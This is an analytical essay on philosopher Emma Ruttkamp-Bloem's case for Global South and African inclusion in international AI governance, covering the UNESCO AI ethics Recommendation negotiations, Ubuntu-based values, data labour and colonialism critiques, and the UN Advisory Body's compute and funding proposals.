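# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem on the inclusion of the Global South in international AI governance

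## 2020 to 2021: Writing the UNESCO Recommendation with more than Northern voices

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is a South African philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and has helped to write international guidance on it. Her main complaint is that Africa supplies data and labour to AI companies based elsewhere but has little say in the standards those companies work under. She considers this exclusion unjust in itself and a cause of further harm. People who discuss the problem usually call the richer, mostly Western countries the Global North, and the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific the Global South. Both terms are shorthand, and each covers countries with very little in common.

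Ruttkamp-Bloem came to AI from the philosophy of science, which she teaches at the University of Pretoria. UNESCO (2022) listed her as AI ethics lead at South Africa's Centre for AI Research, a network of research groups at several universities. In April 2020 she joined COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, an independent body of 18 experts that advises UNESCO. She said in the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020) that she wanted "a voice from Africa" to be heard wherever people discuss the values that guide science and technology. She was COMEST's rapporteur in 2022 and its chair by 2024, when she also sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Her most important post for the events of 2020 and 2021 was chair of the Ad Hoc Expert Group (the Expert Group), the 24 specialists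 who wrote the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and it had 193 member states in 2021. Its recommendations, unlike the conventions that states ratify, are not legally binding. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to put a recommendation before their national authorities and to report on what they have done about it, but no court or inspector can make a government comply. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states that agreed AI should not serve mass surveillance were known to use it for that purpose.

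Plenty of AI ethics guidance existed before the Expert Group met. The group's list of it, in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), includes work by the European Union, the Council of Europe, the G7, the World Economic Forum and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Africa appears in the list through an African Union working group. Even the G20 principles, which Brazil, India and South Africa endorsed, came from a text the OECD had written. Before the Recommendation was adopted, Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut, in the interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, that the groups behind such guidelines had at most one African member. She added that the African perspective sometimes came in only as "some kind of token".

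### From 24 experts to 193 states

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its members, ordered the text in November 2019, and the Director-General appointed the 24 experts in March 2020, balancing the seats across UNESCO's regions. The number of African experts is unclear. In the Rathenau transcript, Ruttkamp-Bloem counts "four experts from each region in Africa", but she probably meant four from each of UNESCO's six regional groups, which makes exactly 24. The literal reading is hardly plausible, because the African Union divides the continent into five regions and 20 of the 24 seats would have been African. If she did mean UNESCO's regions, the African group had four seats, and perhaps one or two of the four experts from the Arab states were North African.

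On that reading, Africans were still a small minority in the group, but members from Europe and North America were now a minority too. Ruttkamp-Bloem's contrast with earlier groups therefore holds up, though it rests more on the group's overall composition than on the number of Africans in it. She said her goal as chair was to "include and reflect" the expertise of every member (Burger, 2020, *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*).

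COVID-19 forced the experts to work online, and they produced a first version in about six weeks, by mid-May 2020. UNESCO then opened it to comment. According to the cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), more than 800 people or groups responded through a public website, more than 500 people joined regional video meetings, and about 500 more attended workshops run by partner organisations. Together, these participants made over 50,000 comments. The experts revised the text in August and sent it to governments in September.

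UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes how member states then took over the text. Forty-eight members, a quarter of the total, sent written comments by the end of 2020. Delegates from 102 members met online in April 2021, with a chair from Kuwait and a rapporteur from Namibia. They made so little progress in five days that they added three weeks of consultations, in which 130 experts from 70 countries worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Delegates settled the text at a second formal session in June. The United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, was not a member of UNESCO at the time and took part only as an observer.

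Ruttkamp-Bloem had told the Rathenau Instituut how important it was to her that the draft rested on values rather than legal norms, because values let in perspectives from all over the world and can move faster than law. In the September draft, the experts declined to equate ethics with law or human rights. Some states objected, fearing that readers would consider human rights law inadequate and replace it with ethics. As chair of the Expert Group, Ruttkamp-Bloem assured them that nobody intended to replace law. The states still insisted on a clear ranking, with human rights law at the top and ethical values as guidance for a fast-moving technology. The final version does not include the phrase in which the experts declined to equate ethics with law or human rights.

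Russia also proposed adding that states would apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already implied in a non-binding text, but they accepted it. UNESCO records that the members adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a counted vote, on 23 November 2021.

### What happened to "living in harmony"

The experts wanted at least one value in the text to come from outside the Western canon, and they called it "living in harmony". Ruttkamp-Bloem traces its core to Ubuntu, a southern African ethical idea that a person is a person through other people. As she explained the idea to the Rathenau Instituut, anyone who denies another person dignity also gives up their own. She said the part about living in harmony with nature came from Latin American and Asian thought, and she has elsewhere mentioned Buddhism and Taoism as sources.

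The value went through three wordings. The last column below follows UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published edition of the adopted text.

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | "diminished when others are diminished in any way" | the same | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
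| Relations with others | harmony, a common good | an "uncalculated bond of solidarity", tending towards consensus and harmony | the same bond, tending towards care for others |
| Human rights | no mention | no mention | "consistent with human rights and fundamental freedoms" |
| What AI should not undermine | people's safety | people's safety | people's safety, and their "freedom and autonomous decision-making" |

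In 2023 Ruttkamp-Bloem called the final wording a decent compromise, but said the value had lost a good part of its cultural content. The comparison mostly supports her view. Changing "diminished" to "thrives" altered the meaning. Under the first wording, harm to one person is already harm to others, whether or not they notice it, which is the distinctive claim of Ubuntu. Almost any European social democrat could accept the second wording. The final text also dropped consensus and harmony, and added individual autonomy to a value that was supposed to be about connection.

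But the passage also gained its most communal phrase, the "uncalculated bond of solidarity", which was added after the public consultation and remained after the negotiation.

None of the three wordings contains the word Ubuntu, and during the talks the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph on interconnected humans came from. The UNESCO report records the answer as Ubuntu, with references to the philosophers Moeketsi Letseka, John Mbiti and Mogobe Ramose, and with Mbiti's formula, "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". The delegation could not tell from the paragraph which tradition it drew on, and neither can a government official who reads the adopted text today without the negotiating record.

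### Duties, rights and what a person is

Peace, care and solidarity all survived. Ruttkamp-Bloem's answer to whether anything of substance was lost depends on a debate among African philosophers about what a person is and whether rights or duties come first.

She draws mostly on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who defended a "moderate communitarianism" in 1997. Gyekye starts from the fact that nobody chooses to be born among other people. If individuals came before communities, joining one would be optional, and communities would exist only because enough people happened to join. Gyekye rejects both consequences because he thinks humans are social by nature. On his view, the common good therefore consists of things any human being needs, such as peace, dignity and respect, rather than the sum of what each person wants.

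In Gyekye's view, individuals have rights and the same moral standing as the community. But they also have duties to others, and these duties have the same status as their rights. Nobody may use a right in a way that destroys peace or solidarity.

Motsamai Molefe, a South African philosopher, goes further. Molefe argues against the philosopher James Griffin's view that human rights exist to protect each person's ability to choose and pursue a life, which requires autonomy, liberty and some basic welfare. For Molefe, personhood in African thought concerns other people first. It calls for virtues that respond to their needs, and the duties to meet those needs take priority even over rights. Molefe bases this on human dependence. People can become persons in the full sense only in a society that gives them decent conditions for it, so its members owe one another those conditions.

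If either philosopher is right, a guideline that lists only individual rights leaves out half of morality or puts it in the wrong order. Ruttkamp-Bloem gives privacy as an example in TUM IEAI's *Reflections on AI*, an interview with the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich. She says people in a collectivist tradition will spell out privacy differently from people in an individualist one, but will take it just as seriously. Suppose a company wants health records from a village. For someone who thinks privacy protects only the individual, each patient's signature more or less settles the matter, but someone who thinks as Gyekye does would also want to know how the disclosure affects relatives and neighbours who signed nothing.

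Ruttkamp-Bloem also makes the practical argument that people follow rules more readily when the rules use terms they recognise. This empirical claim is plausible, but she offers no evidence about compliance to support it.

African philosophers disagree about individual rights. The Nigerian political theorist Claude Ake held that African thought includes communal duties but no individual rights. Kwasi Wiredu, Thaddeus Metz and Bernard Matolino accept individual rights to different degrees. Ubuntu is also a southern African idea, and it is not obvious why it should represent thought in Senegal or Egypt. If there is no single African view, it is hard to say exactly what the diplomats lost.

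Ruttkamp-Bloem concedes most of this. She describes the positions as a continuum, warns against treating Africa as homogeneous, and grants that Western philosophy has its own critics of individualism, such as Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel. Her argument needs only the claim that the relation between rights and duties is an open question in African thought, and that global rules should not assume one answer to it without saying so. The disagreement among the philosophers supports that claim. But it weakens the contrast she sometimes draws between an individualist West and a communal Africa, since the thinkers she cites give reason to distrust both descriptions.

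The more serious worry is that once a text allows cultures to read human rights in their own way, a government can cite culture to excuse surveillance or the silencing of dissidents. Molefe's ranking of duties above rights would suit such a government, whatever Molefe intends. According to the UNESCO report, Iran and Russia tried in 2021 to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights from a paragraph on cultural diversity, and the other delegations refused. Under the adopted text, states should take "local customs and religious traditions" into full consideration, "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

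Ruttkamp-Bloem answers that international law sets the limit. Cultures may interpret a value, but not in a way that negates it. She told TUM IEAI that there are "different articulations of shared values", and that AI ethics is a tool for spotting human rights violations, not a threat to human rights. This meets the worry, but it has a drawback she does not dwell on. If human rights law wins every real conflict, African ethics can affect how people word and apply a right, and can add duties alongside it, but can never outweigh it. Gyekye's position fits fairly comfortably within that limit, but Molefe's does not, because it puts duties first. In effect, Ruttkamp-Bloem sides with the moderates. Her complaint about the lost wording is about how the text expresses and explains shared values, not how it ranks them.

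### Solidarity, benefit-sharing and the first years of use

The member states formally agreed with her on one point, acknowledging in the preamble that low- and middle-income countries "have their own capacity but have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". The experts had included the point about underrepresentation in their first version and added the words about capacity in the second.

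The UNESCO Recommendation's objectives include fair access to AI and sharing its benefits, with special regard to what poorer countries need and contribute. Technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity" towards those furthest behind, and should ensure that those countries share in the benefits of AI and can take part in developing and using it. Member states should also help poorer countries join international discussions of AI governance, for instance by funding their participation, ensuring equal regional participation and making it easier for people to travel to meetings. Travel matters because African researchers have missed conferences when they could not get visas.

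The negotiators softened the September draft here too, changing "an obligation of solidarity" to a responsibility. The draft had also defined fairness as implying that benefits be shared locally, nationally and internationally. In the adopted version, fairness implies an inclusive approach that makes benefits "available and accessible to all", and only the sentence about advanced countries still refers to sharing them. Access is weaker than a share, since a country can have access to a product merely by being allowed to buy it. The clauses on solidarity and benefit-sharing do not specify an amount, a deadline or who should pay.

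UNESCO did promise one concrete service, a "readiness assessment" for any member that wants one. It covers a country's laws, skills, research, infrastructure and social conditions, is carried out with the government and through local consultations, and ends in policy advice. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission in November 2025 that the assessment was "currently being implemented in over 70 countries", which is the best available figure for uptake going into 2026. That figure includes both countries that have finished and countries that have only begun. Ramos (2025), in *From code to cooperation*, made a larger claim, that the Recommendation was already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries. But a country that has agreed to an assessment has not necessarily changed its strategy, and Gabriela Ramos, who had led the work inside UNESCO, was running for its top post at the time.

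The findings are still useful, and some are sobering. In South Africa, one of the first countries to apply the Recommendation, the assessment found that 15 per cent of people had basic computing skills, compared with a world average of about 44 per cent. In Kenya, 17 per cent of the rural population and 44 per cent of the urban population had an internet connection. The assessment in Senegal found farming and environmental models that failed in the countryside because their data came from French-speaking cities.

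Most of the money for this work seems to come from the North. UNESCO lists programmes funded by Japan for 24 countries, by the European Commission for 18 and by the Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, for 15. If none of these overlap, outside donors have paid for 57 of the 70-odd assessments.

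## 2021 to 2023: Data, labour and the injustice of not being heard

Ruttkamp-Bloem describes Africa's position more harshly than the UNESCO Recommendation does. She told the Rathenau Instituut that the Global North always sees Africa as "some kind of dumping ground". She said that Africans supply labour without having a say in the standards, and that in most cases they do not own the data they generate for foreign companies such as Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber.

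Her first example was self-driving cars, whose makers need people to label images of city traffic so that a model can learn what is in them. According to Ruttkamp-Bloem, these companies use workers in West Africa who live in terrible conditions, work in something like a sweatshop, earn almost nothing and will never have access to the cars. Her second example was a digital doctor app introduced in Tanzania. She said it was worthless at first because all its data came from the Global North, and that it took almost two years to become useful.

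### How well the examples hold up

Ruttkamp-Bloem did not name the car company, the West African country or the app, and she gave no source, so both stories are hard to check. A related case in Kenya is better documented. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (Salami, 2024) describes how Sama, a Californian data-labelling company, had about 200 Kenyans screen graphic and illegal content for Facebook. Some earned as little as $1.50 an hour, though Salami adds that investigations and court action later led to a review. The case supports the general complaint about pay, but it concerns content moderation in East Africa, not work on street scenes in West Africa.

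The division of labour she described still exists. Kate Kallot, founder of the Kenyan AI company Amini, said in The Interview's *Kate Kallot, AI founder* (2026) that many young Africans, some with computer science training, "are left at data labelling roles at the bottom of the value chain". Kallot has an interest in saying this because her company builds AI infrastructure in Africa.

The Tanzanian app may have been Ada, a symptom checker from the Berlin company Ada Health, but this is a guess. HIT Consultant (2018) reported plans for a Swahili version, to be used first in East Africa. However, Ada is a poor fit for Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint about apps that "just get dumped on us". According to MobiHealthNews' *Ada Health launches Swahili language version of its app*, the company worked with Muhimbili University in Dar es Salaam to adapt the app to the region's language, culture and medical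 needs.

Her general point about medical data has better support than the story does, and some of it comes from Ada Health itself. In *Investigating the Potential for Clinical Decision Support in Sub-Saharan Africa With AFYA*, a study plan from the company and Muhimbili University, Schmude, Salim and colleagues (2022) warn against assuming that results from rich countries will hold in poor ones. The tools rest on medical data biased towards rich countries, which also have different health systems and differently trained staff. The team planned to test a diagnostic aid on at least 50 patients at a busy district hospital in Dar es Salaam, starting in October 2021. In May 2026 Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, listed two plans for the research programme and no results.

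Ruttkamp-Bloem says foreign companies take Africa's data, but she also speaks of a "data desert" in Africa. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. Ride-hailing and social media apps collect records of trips, contacts and habits, which are valuable to whoever runs the service. African developers lack text, speech and medical records in a form they can use to train models.

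It is also unclear what owning the data would mean. Data protection laws let people object to some uses of their personal information, but they do not normally make it property or give anyone a share of the profits. Salami counted 36 African countries with such laws in 2023, ten of which had no authority to enforce them. Even if every African country had such a law and an authority to enforce it, Africans would still not own their data in the sense Ruttkamp-Bloem seems to want.

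### Ethics dumping and data colonialism

Ethics dumping usually means moving a practice that would be restricted at home to a country with weaker rules. The term came from the European Commission, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied it to AI in 2019. In 2023 Ruttkamp-Bloem used it to describe technology companies moving "core operations" to countries with weak AI regulation. She thought Africa was especially exposed to this because few of its states had a national AI strategy.

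"Core" is an odd word for this, since in her example the companies moved the labelling and presumably kept the design of the cars and the models at home. Others use the term for experiments. Research ICT Africa's *Decolonising AI* (2022) links it to trials of high-risk technology in formerly colonised places. Salami's example is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tried out its tools on the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, supposedly to use them later in the United States and Britain. The Nigerian case fits that purpose better than the Kenyan one, since the American election that made the firm notorious was in 2016.

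The two senses call for different remedies. Labour law and purchasing standards could protect people who label images, while voters need rules about who may experiment on them. A national AI strategy doesn't guarantee either of these remedies. *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 countries had adopted such a strategy by 2025 and that the African Union had published one for the continent, so this part of Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint is getting out of date.

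She thinks the problem extends beyond Africa. In 2024 she told TUM IEAI that the whole world is at risk from AI, so even one place without protection is a problem. Ethics dumping is one reason to believe this, since a company can evade European rules more easily if it can do the restricted work elsewhere and sell the product in Europe.

Many critics call the whole pattern data colonialism. They say companies take data from poorer regions much as colonial powers took land and raw materials, and keep the value. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the idea. *Towards Ethical and Responsible AI* (Abraham, 2025) draws on them and on the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. In its version, companies extract records of local life, turn them into private property abroad and sell them back as "solutions" with foreign assumptions built in.

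*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) made the best-known African version of the argument. Birhane argues that corporations pursuing profit have taken over the colonising role of governments, using software instead of force. One example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge about the continent's people. The criticism is aimed at a business model that imposes its own values and crowds out local products, not at AI or even Western AI. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) also applied theories of colonialism to AI. Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind, so some of the criticism came from inside the industry.

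Ruttkamp-Bloem makes the charge that others call "data colonialism", but in milder terms, and she does not use the phrase in either interview or in her 2023 argument. She wants Africans to adopt AI and benefit from it, and thinks they will do so fully only if they can trust it.

The colonial comparison is stronger for lost industry than for lost property. Data can be copied, so a passenger whose trip an app records loses nothing identifiable, whereas a farmer whose land was seized no longer had it. But colonies also lost the chance to build industries on their own raw materials. Abraham interviewed 45 AI developers in Nigeria and Ghana. One said, "We are good enough to clean the data, not to analyse it", and another said that when it is time for serious modelling, "they ship the data abroad".

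These interviews are among the more useful recent evidence, but they have limits, several of which Abraham acknowledges. Fifteen experts recruited the other 30 participants from a network of Google developers. Most participants were men, and most were in Nigeria. Abraham also used postcolonial theory to sort the answers, which made colonial themes likely to emerge. Developers are not labellers, so although the interviews show that skilled people feel shut out of the better work, they provide little evidence about sweatshops.

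In *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, Barrett (2026), a doctoral student in computer science, objects by contrast that terms like data colonialism "fall short of capturing the reality of the Global Majority", meaning most of the world's people. Barrett argues that every major technological leap in the world economy, from the age of slavery onwards, has involved the exploitation of Africans, so a special word for the latest case makes it look newer than it is. This dispute is more about emphasis than facts, and Barrett, Okolo and others use the term without objection in their 2025 paper.

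Barrett's proposal challenges Ruttkamp-Bloem more. Colonial powers and lenders pushed African countries to grow cash crops for export, and the countries suffered when prices fell. Barrett thinks data could become the next cash crop if Africans collect it mainly to make other people's systems more diverse. She wants Africans to own and run their data projects and to break off exploitative relationships with foreign technology companies. She also distrusts AI readiness reports by outside institutions, which rank African countries near the bottom and then shape the terms of investment. UNESCO's readiness assessments are gentler because governments ask for them, but the assessments also rely on Northern donors. Ruttkamp-Bloem mostly asks for a fair place in the existing system, and Barrett doubts that the system is worth joining on those terms.

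### How exclusion and harm might feed each other

In 2023 Ruttkamp-Bloem went beyond criticising the exclusion of Africans from discussions about AI. She argued that it helps to produce harmful systems, which then make the exclusion worse. Her argument combines two pairs of concepts.

The first pair comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who coined the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience or explain it to others. Fricker's best-known example is women who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

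The second pair comes from Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. A system causes representational harm when it reinforces the low standing of a group defined by, for instance, race, class or gender. It causes allocation harm when it withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a loan.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's social position affects what they know and which concepts they have for it.
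2. Supposedly global debates about AI ethics mostly leave Africans out and give African work too little recognition.
3. This wrongs Africans in both of Fricker's senses, because others discount their expertise and conduct the debate in Western terms.
4. The people who build and regulate AI therefore miss knowledge that would have exposed faults, and the faulty systems cause representational and allocation harm.
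5. Representational harm strengthens the prejudice behind testimonial injustice. Allocation harm, especially in education, deprives people of the means to develop and spread their own concepts, which is hermeneutical injustice.
6. Africans are then even less likely to be heard, and the cycle starts again.

Ruttkamp-Bloem only implies the fourth step, but the argument fails without it. She calls the loop probable and says a study of the social systems around AI might well confirm it, though she does not claim to have done that study.

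One of Abraham's interviewees described a case that shows how the loop could work. An AI teaching tool marked the interviewee's accent as wrong and kept flagging students because they "did not sound 'standard'". Suppose the makers had trained it mostly on American and British speech and had no West African colleague to object. Treating an accent as a mistake is representational harm. If a school used the results to decide who could take an advanced course, that would be allocation harm. Fewer of the students would go on to work on speech technology, and those who did would have a reputation for speaking badly. The makers of the next tool would then hear just as little from West Africa.

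Only the first part of this story is known to have happened. The interviewee gave no error rate, and speech models improve so quickly that a tool that failed during Abraham's research may work well by late 2026. To measure the error rate properly, researchers would have people with different accents read the same sentences to each new model, and would repeat the test in languages such as Yoruba and Ewe.

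The consequences can be much more serious than a school mark. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that activists and human rights groups allege that online platforms' neglect of Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages was partly to blame for the violence that followed the murder of Hundessa, a well-known singer.

The interviews support the testimonial half of the argument better than the hermeneutical half. One developer said that people look at a Nigerian who works on AI as if that were impossible, "but if it is someone from Europe, they are a genius". Others said that clients prefer foreign firms because they fear a Nigerian would sell their data. Some of these clients seem to be African, so the prejudice does not come only from the North. But the developers do not seem to lack the concepts to describe their situation. The one whose students were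 flagged went on to ask, "But who defines standard?" That is a precise criticism, but nobody with power over the tool was listening.

Exclusion also has causes other than prejudice. Another developer said the big conferences were too expensive, and a high registration fee keeps out researchers who cannot afford it, even if everybody respects them. This may well be unfair, but it is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

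### Would more African participants change the systems?

The main rival explanation is money. Companies build good products for customers who can pay, so they may neglect an African language however many Africans they consult. Poverty would then explain both the bad tools and the lack of African participation, even if neither caused the other. Birhane leans towards this explanation, since she blames a business model that puts profit first. If this is right, hiring more Africans would change little while the incentives stayed the same.

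Comparing languages could help to separate the explanations. Icelandic has a few hundred thousand speakers, most of them well off, and Hausa has tens of millions, most of them poor. If companies serve Icelandic better, the reason may be its speakers' wealth, but it may also be that Iceland has a government that can get a company's attention. Better evidence would come from comparing African languages with similar numbers of speakers and similar incomes, where only one language's speakers had helped to design a product. Testing the second half of the loop would require a separate study of whether people whom AI systems misjudge lose credibility or education as a result.

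There are some signs that participation affects which AI tools are built and how they are designed. Birhane mentions a Kenyan researcher, Wayua, whose team built a model to detect early disease in cassava, a staple crop that a company in California has little reason to think about. Ada Health concluded that its tool for doctors in rich countries might not suit clinics with few doctors, and developed a simpler chat version for staff with less training. It also kept the prototype in English after consulting the Tanzanian health workers who would use it, although an outsider keen on inclusion might have insisted on Swahili.

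These examples do not refute the commercial explanation, because somebody had to pay for the work in each case. Participation and money probably both matter, since a product needs funding to get built and may solve the wrong problem if nobody involved knows the place. This supports a weaker version of Ruttkamp-Bloem's fourth step, in which exclusion is one of several causes of bad systems.

Her remedies address participation much more than money. She calls for diverse international technology teams, easier travel between Africa and the North for people who work on AI, invitations for African speakers and recognition of the skills that Africa already has. All seem worth doing, and most are cheap. But they wouldn't resolve her complaints to the Rathenau Instituut, because none would raise a labeller's pay or give anyone a share in the data. They would also mainly help people who already have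 degrees and passports. Barrett makes a similar point about African AI organisations, where class affects who gets technical training, who knows politicians and who can raise funds.

Masakhane, a grassroots group that works on language technology for African languages, comes closer to addressing ownership. Ruttkamp-Bloem cites it as an example of African values in practice. Under its principles, Africans should decide which data represents their communities, keep ultimate ownership of it and know how others use it. According to Barrett, the group also discourages "parachute research", in which outsiders collect what they need and leave little behind.

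Masakhane also lists openness among its principles, which is hard to reconcile with ownership. Researchers in Lagos or Kigali benefit when anyone can download a set of Yoruba recordings, but so does a company in California, which can train a commercial model on them. A licence could require payment or restrict some uses, but to enforce it the group would have to find out who had used the recordings and be able to afford a lawyer.

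## 2023 to 2024: Compute, capacity and shared benefits at the UN

Masakhane's trouble with licences comes partly from a lack of money and legal help, which a small group of researchers cannot easily fix but governments acting together might. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) to analyse how the world governs AI and recommend improvements, but it had no power to make rules.

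The body had 38 members and a secretary, all serving in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists ministers, academics and campaigners alongside executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Ruttkamp-Bloem was one of four members who worked in Africa, with Seydina Moussa Ndiaye from Senegal, Philip Thigo from Kenya and Mohamed Farahat from Egypt. These four were about a tenth of the 39 people on the body, while African countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's membership. Abeba Birhane, who wrote about the algorithmic colonisation of Africa, was also a member but worked in Ireland, and the co-chair James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, comes from Zimbabwe.

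The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members called it a "majority consensus" and did not expect everyone to endorse every point. The findings are therefore those of the body as a whole, and Ruttkamp-Bloem may not agree with all of them.

### The countries that belonged to nothing

The UN Advisory Body checked which countries had joined each of a sample of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the OECD and G20 principles, a G7 ministerial statement, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none.

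| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 | 0% |

The count depends on which initiatives were sampled. The seven countries that had joined all of them are the members of the G7, and only they could issue the G7's statement. The count also leaves out the UNESCO Recommendation and regional work such as the African Union's. But dropping the G7 and the G20 from the sample would not lower the African figure, since those 48 countries had not joined any of the other five initiatives either. A bigger weakness is that the count doesn't measure how much say a country had in the declarations it signed. The six African countries that had joined at least one initiative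 may have had little influence on the wording.

The body thought exclusion also affected what the initiatives discussed. Access to training data and computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war were priorities for some regions but got relatively little attention. This gives some support to Ruttkamp-Bloem's view that the people in charge miss what excluded people know, though it concerns meeting agendas, not faults in products.

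Earlier in 2024 Ruttkamp-Bloem had told TUM IEAI that she wanted the whole world included in the conversation about AI because today's decisions will shape the lives of future generations, and Africa has the youngest population of any continent. She also complained that people who talk about "leaving no one behind" usually mean only the poor of the Global South, when people in the North are at risk too. Ethics dumping is one reason to agree with her that even one unprotected place is a problem. The UN Advisory Body adds that governments competing for AI companies may weaken their rules on safety and rights, and that their neighbours may then do the same.

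She added that international regulation will sometimes be the only protection people have. This is plausible for people whose government has no AI law and whose courts barely function, but the existing international rules give them little protection. The UNESCO Recommendation is not binding, and the UN Advisory Body did not propose a binding treaty on AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem pointed out that the Advisory Body's interim report made international law the bottom line for governing AI, and human rights treaties do bind the states that ratify them. But a farmer in Malawi who wants to use such a treaty against a foreign company still needs a court or regulator at home.

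### How little compute Africa has

Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. The UN Advisory Body called it one of the biggest barriers to entering the field. According to its report, developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters, and only one African country had a cluster in the top 300.

The first of these figures is weaker than it looks. According to a footnote, most such clusters have no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that advanced AI depends on, so the ranking is only a proxy. The claim can also be true only if China is not counted as a developing country, although it calls itself one and has some of these machines.

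Data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the computers can draw, is a more useful indicator, although data centres also handle banking, video and much else. Africa had less than 1 per cent of the world's capacity and 18 per cent of its people, according to the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025). The Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body, counted 360 megawatts in operation and estimated Africa's share at 0.6 per cent, according to Mzekandaba's *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (2026).

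Other counts differ. Okonji (2026), in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*, quotes the analyst Guy Zibi, who puts the figure at 500 to 600 megawatts. In The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* (2026), an official of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, describes 500 megawatts as 1 per cent of the world total. However, 500 megawatts is about 0.4 per cent of the newspaper's own world total of 122 gigawatts.

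Zibi estimates that Africa's share of the world's AI compute is lower still, at roughly 0.2 per cent, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* (2026).

Construction is unlikely to change this soon. TechAfrica News (2026) reported a forecast that African capacity would triple by 2030, to about 1.2 gigawatts, while world capacity quadrupled. The forecasters expected Africa's share to stay "broadly flat", but if both growth figures are right, it will fall by a quarter.

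### What the UN Advisory Body proposed

The body made seven recommendations. Two of them, a forum for comparing technical standards and a small AI office inside the UN, were mostly about coordination. The other five relate more directly to Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint.

**A capacity development network** would link training and computing centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. Capacity building here means helping a country acquire the skills, institutions and infrastructure to develop, use and govern AI. For example, a team in Burkina Faso that wanted to build a model to recognise crop diseases could apply to the nearest centre, which would provide time on a machine in the network, training data and someone to teach the team to use them. The team could then test the model in a sandbox, a controlled setting, before farmers relied on it. The network would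 also train public officials and send promising people on fellowships to universities and companies.

**A global fund for AI** would pay for much of this. Governments, companies and charities would contribute money, computing time or other help in kind. The UN Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year. It wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by paying for shared computers and for data sets that no company has a commercial reason to assemble. The computers could train small and medium-sized models, for instance to advise farmers in their own language. The Advisory Body did not promise poor countries the most advanced machines, which even rich countries struggle to get.

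It is doubtful that companies would give the fund the money expected of them. Big technology companies were set to spend more than $320 billion on AI in 2025, according to *AI at the EU–AU Summit* (2025), a blog post from the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. They could afford the top of the body's range, which is a little more than one day of that spending. But the body itself reported that an existing UN fund for development goals had received only $83,155 from the private sector since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024.

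**A global AI data framework** would set common terms for the data used to train AI. A UN agency, such as its commission on trade law, would start a process to agree on definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts. It would also promote data trusts, in which people keep their legal rights but let trustees control access to their data on terms the group has set. A trust for Yoruba recordings could let universities use them for free and make companies pay. Its trustees could pursue anyone who broke the terms, so speakers would not each have to do so themselves.

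However, the framework would not create new rights over data, and its results need not be binding. It would give Africans a better way to use the rights they already have, but this is less than the ownership Ruttkamp-Bloem seems to want.

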